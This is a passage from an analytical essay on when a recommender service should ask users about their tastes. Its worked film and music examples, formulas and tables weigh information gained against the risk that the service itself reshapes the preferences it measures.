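Asking again wouldn't solve Knight's problem, because a listener who has never learned to enjoy hip-hop will truthfully say that she doesn't like it. Knight recommends more exploration, longer tests, and models that treat familiarity as caused by the platform. But exploration also influences listeners. Knight adds up listeners' enjoyment at the time, so a new love of hip-hop counts as a gain, though the same songs would be mismatches if judged by listeners' original answers. More exploration would correct the recommender's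 beliefs under any view, but whether it also benefits listeners depends on which of their preferences we use to judge it.

### When the question changes the answer

The calculations so far assume that answering a question leaves a user's taste as it was. If it doesn't, the value of asking has two parts. Let $V_{\text{none}}$ be the total if the service doesn't ask, $V_{\text{ignored}}$ the total if it asks but ignores the reply, and $V_{\text{used}}$ the total if it asks and follows the reply. Then

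$$V_{\text{used}} - V_{\text{none}} = \underbrace{(V_{\text{used}} - V_{\text{ignored}})}_{\text{information}} + \underbrace{(V_{\text{ignored}} - V_{\text{none}})}_{\text{influence}}$$

Suppose one comedy-lover in ten remembers how good documentaries can be when the film service asks its question, and prefers them from then on. Nobody's taste changes otherwise. Here are the totals before subtracting the burden of answering.

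| Preferences that do the judging | Not asked | Asked, reply ignored | Asked, reply used | Information | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those held each evening | 60 | 54 | 100 | 46 | −6 |
| Those held before the question | 60 | 60 | 94 | 34 | 0 |

The question is still worth 40 when judged by the preferences held each evening. But a company that looked only at the replies would see 54% for comedies and 46% for documentaries, and would value the answer at 46. The extra 6 comes from uncertainty that the question created and then resolved. The answer is worth only 34 when judged by the preferences held before the question, because the service acts on some replies that its own question changed.

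A company could measure both parts by randomly assigning users to three groups, including one whose answers to the question don't affect what they see. For a single question about films, the influence part is probably close to zero, since the stricter trials of asking about behaviour found small effects. It may be larger for longer conversations. The Bluesky interviews, for example, helped people describe better feeds but also seem to have made them harder to please, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

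### Learners who expect to change

People who expect their preferences to change have reason to look for different information now than they otherwise would. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (Benkert, Matysková and Starkov, 2025) studies this in an extension to its main model. A person divides a limited number of tests between two unknown attributes and later makes a decision. The ideal decision is a weighted sum of the attributes, and her loss is the squared distance between her decision and the ideal one. Between the tests and the decision, her weight on the second attribute is multiplied by $c$ with probability $p$.

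A naive learner doesn't expect the change and divides the tests according to her present weights. A sophisticated learner knows about it. Benkert and colleagues show that she should divide the tests as though her present weight on the second attribute, $\alpha_2$, were

$$\hat\alpha_2 = \alpha_2 \sqrt{\max\{1 - p(c-1)^2,\; 0\}}$$

This is smaller than $\alpha_2$ whether the change would raise or lower the weight, because in both cases her later self will respond to the information in a way her present self thinks is wrong.

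A viewer has an hour to sample films before deciding how much to spend on a subscription. She cares equally about how informative and how funny they are, and is equally uncertain about both. With Benkert and colleagues' numbers for uncertainty and testing, a naive viewer splits the hour evenly. If there is an even chance that her concern for humour will double before she decides, a sophisticated viewer spends about 76% of the hour finding out how informative the films are. If there is a one-in-four chance that it will triple, she avoids learning anything about how funny they are, because she expects her later self to overreact to that information. Benkert and colleagues call this strategic ignorance.

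Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that her utilities stay the same.

Whether foresight helps the viewer depends on which of her preferences are used to judge the outcome. In the example with an even chance of doubling, foresight lowers her expected loss from 1.50 to 1.47 when measured by her initial preferences. It raises the loss from 2.33 to 2.58 when measured by the preferences she has when she decides, because she has learned less about something that may now matter more to her. Benkert and colleagues don't favor either standard overall, but they suggest that initial preferences are the better one if the change comes from giving in to temptation, and later preferences if it comes from something like illness or parenthood.

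Which preferences govern therefore affects what a service should ask as well as whether it should ask. If a service is judged by its users' first answers, but they will later choose for themselves, it has reason to give them less information about qualities it expects them to come to overvalue. This is uncomfortably paternalistic, and it would be worse if the service had caused the overvaluing. In Benkert and colleagues' model, the learner can't affect $p$ or $c$, but a film service often can, so it could instead stop pushing comedies and let people learn what they like.

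### Asking before exposure

The first practical rule is to ask before showing anything, although a newcomer may not know enough to answer well. Xia, Zhang and Wang (2026) offer a partial solution in *When and How to Ask*. They showed 328 people a series of imagined conversations with a recommender and asked which reply they preferred. People favoured questions about attributes, such as genre, while the imagined user's wishes were vague, and comparisons between particular items once those wishes became more definite. Only 21% thought attribute questions were enough in all situations, and 25% thought item comparisons were.

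This is evidence about which questions people like, not which ones get accurate answers. But it fits the need to ask early, since a service can ask about genre before showing any films. Comparisons between items depend more on the service, because it chooses the items.

When the service asks again later, it should repeat its first question in the same words, even if it also adds a comparison. Otherwise a different answer could come from the new format rather than a change in taste. The service should also keep the first answer. *ODIN* (2025), which describes a system that turns plain-language questions into database queries, lists the usual remedies for preference drift, such as using only recent feedback or gradually reducing the influence of old answers. These work well for natural drift. But if the service causes the change, they discard or discount the first answer, which is the only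 one the service didn't influence.

### Asking again when something has changed

Asking on a fixed schedule means questioning people whose tastes are stable and missing sudden changes between questions. One alternative is to ask when something goes wrong. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an AI system in training asks a person for help only if its performance drops by a set amount or fails to improve for a set number of steps. The system has a limit on the total number of questions and must wait after each one before asking again.

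The film service could adapt this by asking only users who have been visibly dissatisfied for $n$ evenings in a row. Comedy-lovers would never have to answer. Each documentary-lover would sit through $n$ comedies and then answer, so by original preferences the average is

$$0.6 \times 100 + 0.4 \times (100 - n - 10) = 96 - 0.4n$$

If the service waits 10 evenings, the average is 92, better than the 90 it gets by asking everyone at the start. But if it waits 20 evenings, the documentary-lovers have become satisfied comedy-lovers, so nothing prompts a question and the average is 60. A trigger based on dissatisfaction therefore works only if it reacts faster than the service changes people, and few operators know how fast that is. It also can't detect a change that makes people easier to satisfy.

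A comparison group can help show whether the service changed users' preferences or they drifted naturally. The service would show a small random group of users a balanced mixture of content, then periodically ask them and a sample of other users the same question. If both groups' answers change in the same way, the cause is natural drift, and the service has good reason to ask everyone again. If only the other users' answers change, the service probably caused the change. Asking everyone again would then mostly collect answers the service has shaped, so it should keep the first answers and find out whether people welcome the change.

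This needn't involve many people. If about 40% of users prefer documentaries, roughly 1,500 people in each group would give the service an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points. If each question lowers a user's total by 10, asking 3,000 questions lowers the average total across a million users by 0.03.

Large platforms already run far bigger experiments. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports one on Netflix's recommender with more than 8.5 million subscribers. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) compared Spotify's personalized podcast recommendations with less personalized ones based on popularity, and found that personalization raised the number of podcasts streamed per user by 28.90%. Both studies measured what people consumed, not what they wanted, and both compared one set of recommendations with another. A balanced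 mixture also influences people, but it should at least not push everyone towards comedies.

### What each view recommends

The views disagree about which answer to collect, and therefore about when a service has collected enough.

| Which preferences govern | What to ask | When to stop | When to ask again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present wants | What do you want now? | When the gain by the wants held each evening is below the cost | After any change in wants, whatever caused it |
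| Original answers | What do you want? (before any exposure) | Once the first answer is accurate | To correct a mistake, or on a date the user set |
| Wants without the system | The same question, to users and to a comparison group | When the gain by the no-system baseline is below the cost | When the comparison group's answers move |
| The user's judgment of the change | Which changes, and which methods, would you accept? | When permission would make no difference to what the service does | Before a new kind of influence, or on a date the user set |
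| Every earlier and later self | What do you want, and how much should your other selves count? | When the weighted gain is below the cost, with weights fixed at the start | When a new future self becomes likely, without changing the weights |
| Preferences formed in the asking | The same thing in several ways, with examples and explanations | When the replies agree and further detail isn't worth the effort | When the replies conflict, after a balanced mixture |

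A designer who can't choose among these views can calculate the value of the answer under each one. The service should ask if that value exceeds the burden of asking under every view, and shouldn't ask if it does so under none. This test settles several cases, including the one in which the service converts only one documentary-lover in eight.

In the original example the values are 40, 8 and 0 by initial, current and final preferences, so the views disagree. One reasonable way to decide is to compare the worst mistakes. If the service asks and the answer turns out to be worth 0, it has lost 10. If it doesn't ask and the answer would have been worth 40, it has lost 30. To keep the largest possible loss small, it should ask whenever

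$$V_{\min} + V_{\max} > 2C$$

where $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest values under the competing views and $C$ is the cost. In the example, this favours asking at any cost below 20. The method treats a point under one view as equal to a point under another, which is just as questionable as comparing a person's earlier and later selves. It also gives the most influence to whichever view assigns the largest numbers. For a question about films, where a mistaken question wastes a little of someone's time, these seem acceptable faults. They would matter more for a question that was intrusive or upsetting.

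The service has to make this calculation before it starts showing films. By the twenty-first evening, asking is the wrong choice on all three measures, but only because the service has already changed the preferences of the people who would have answered differently.
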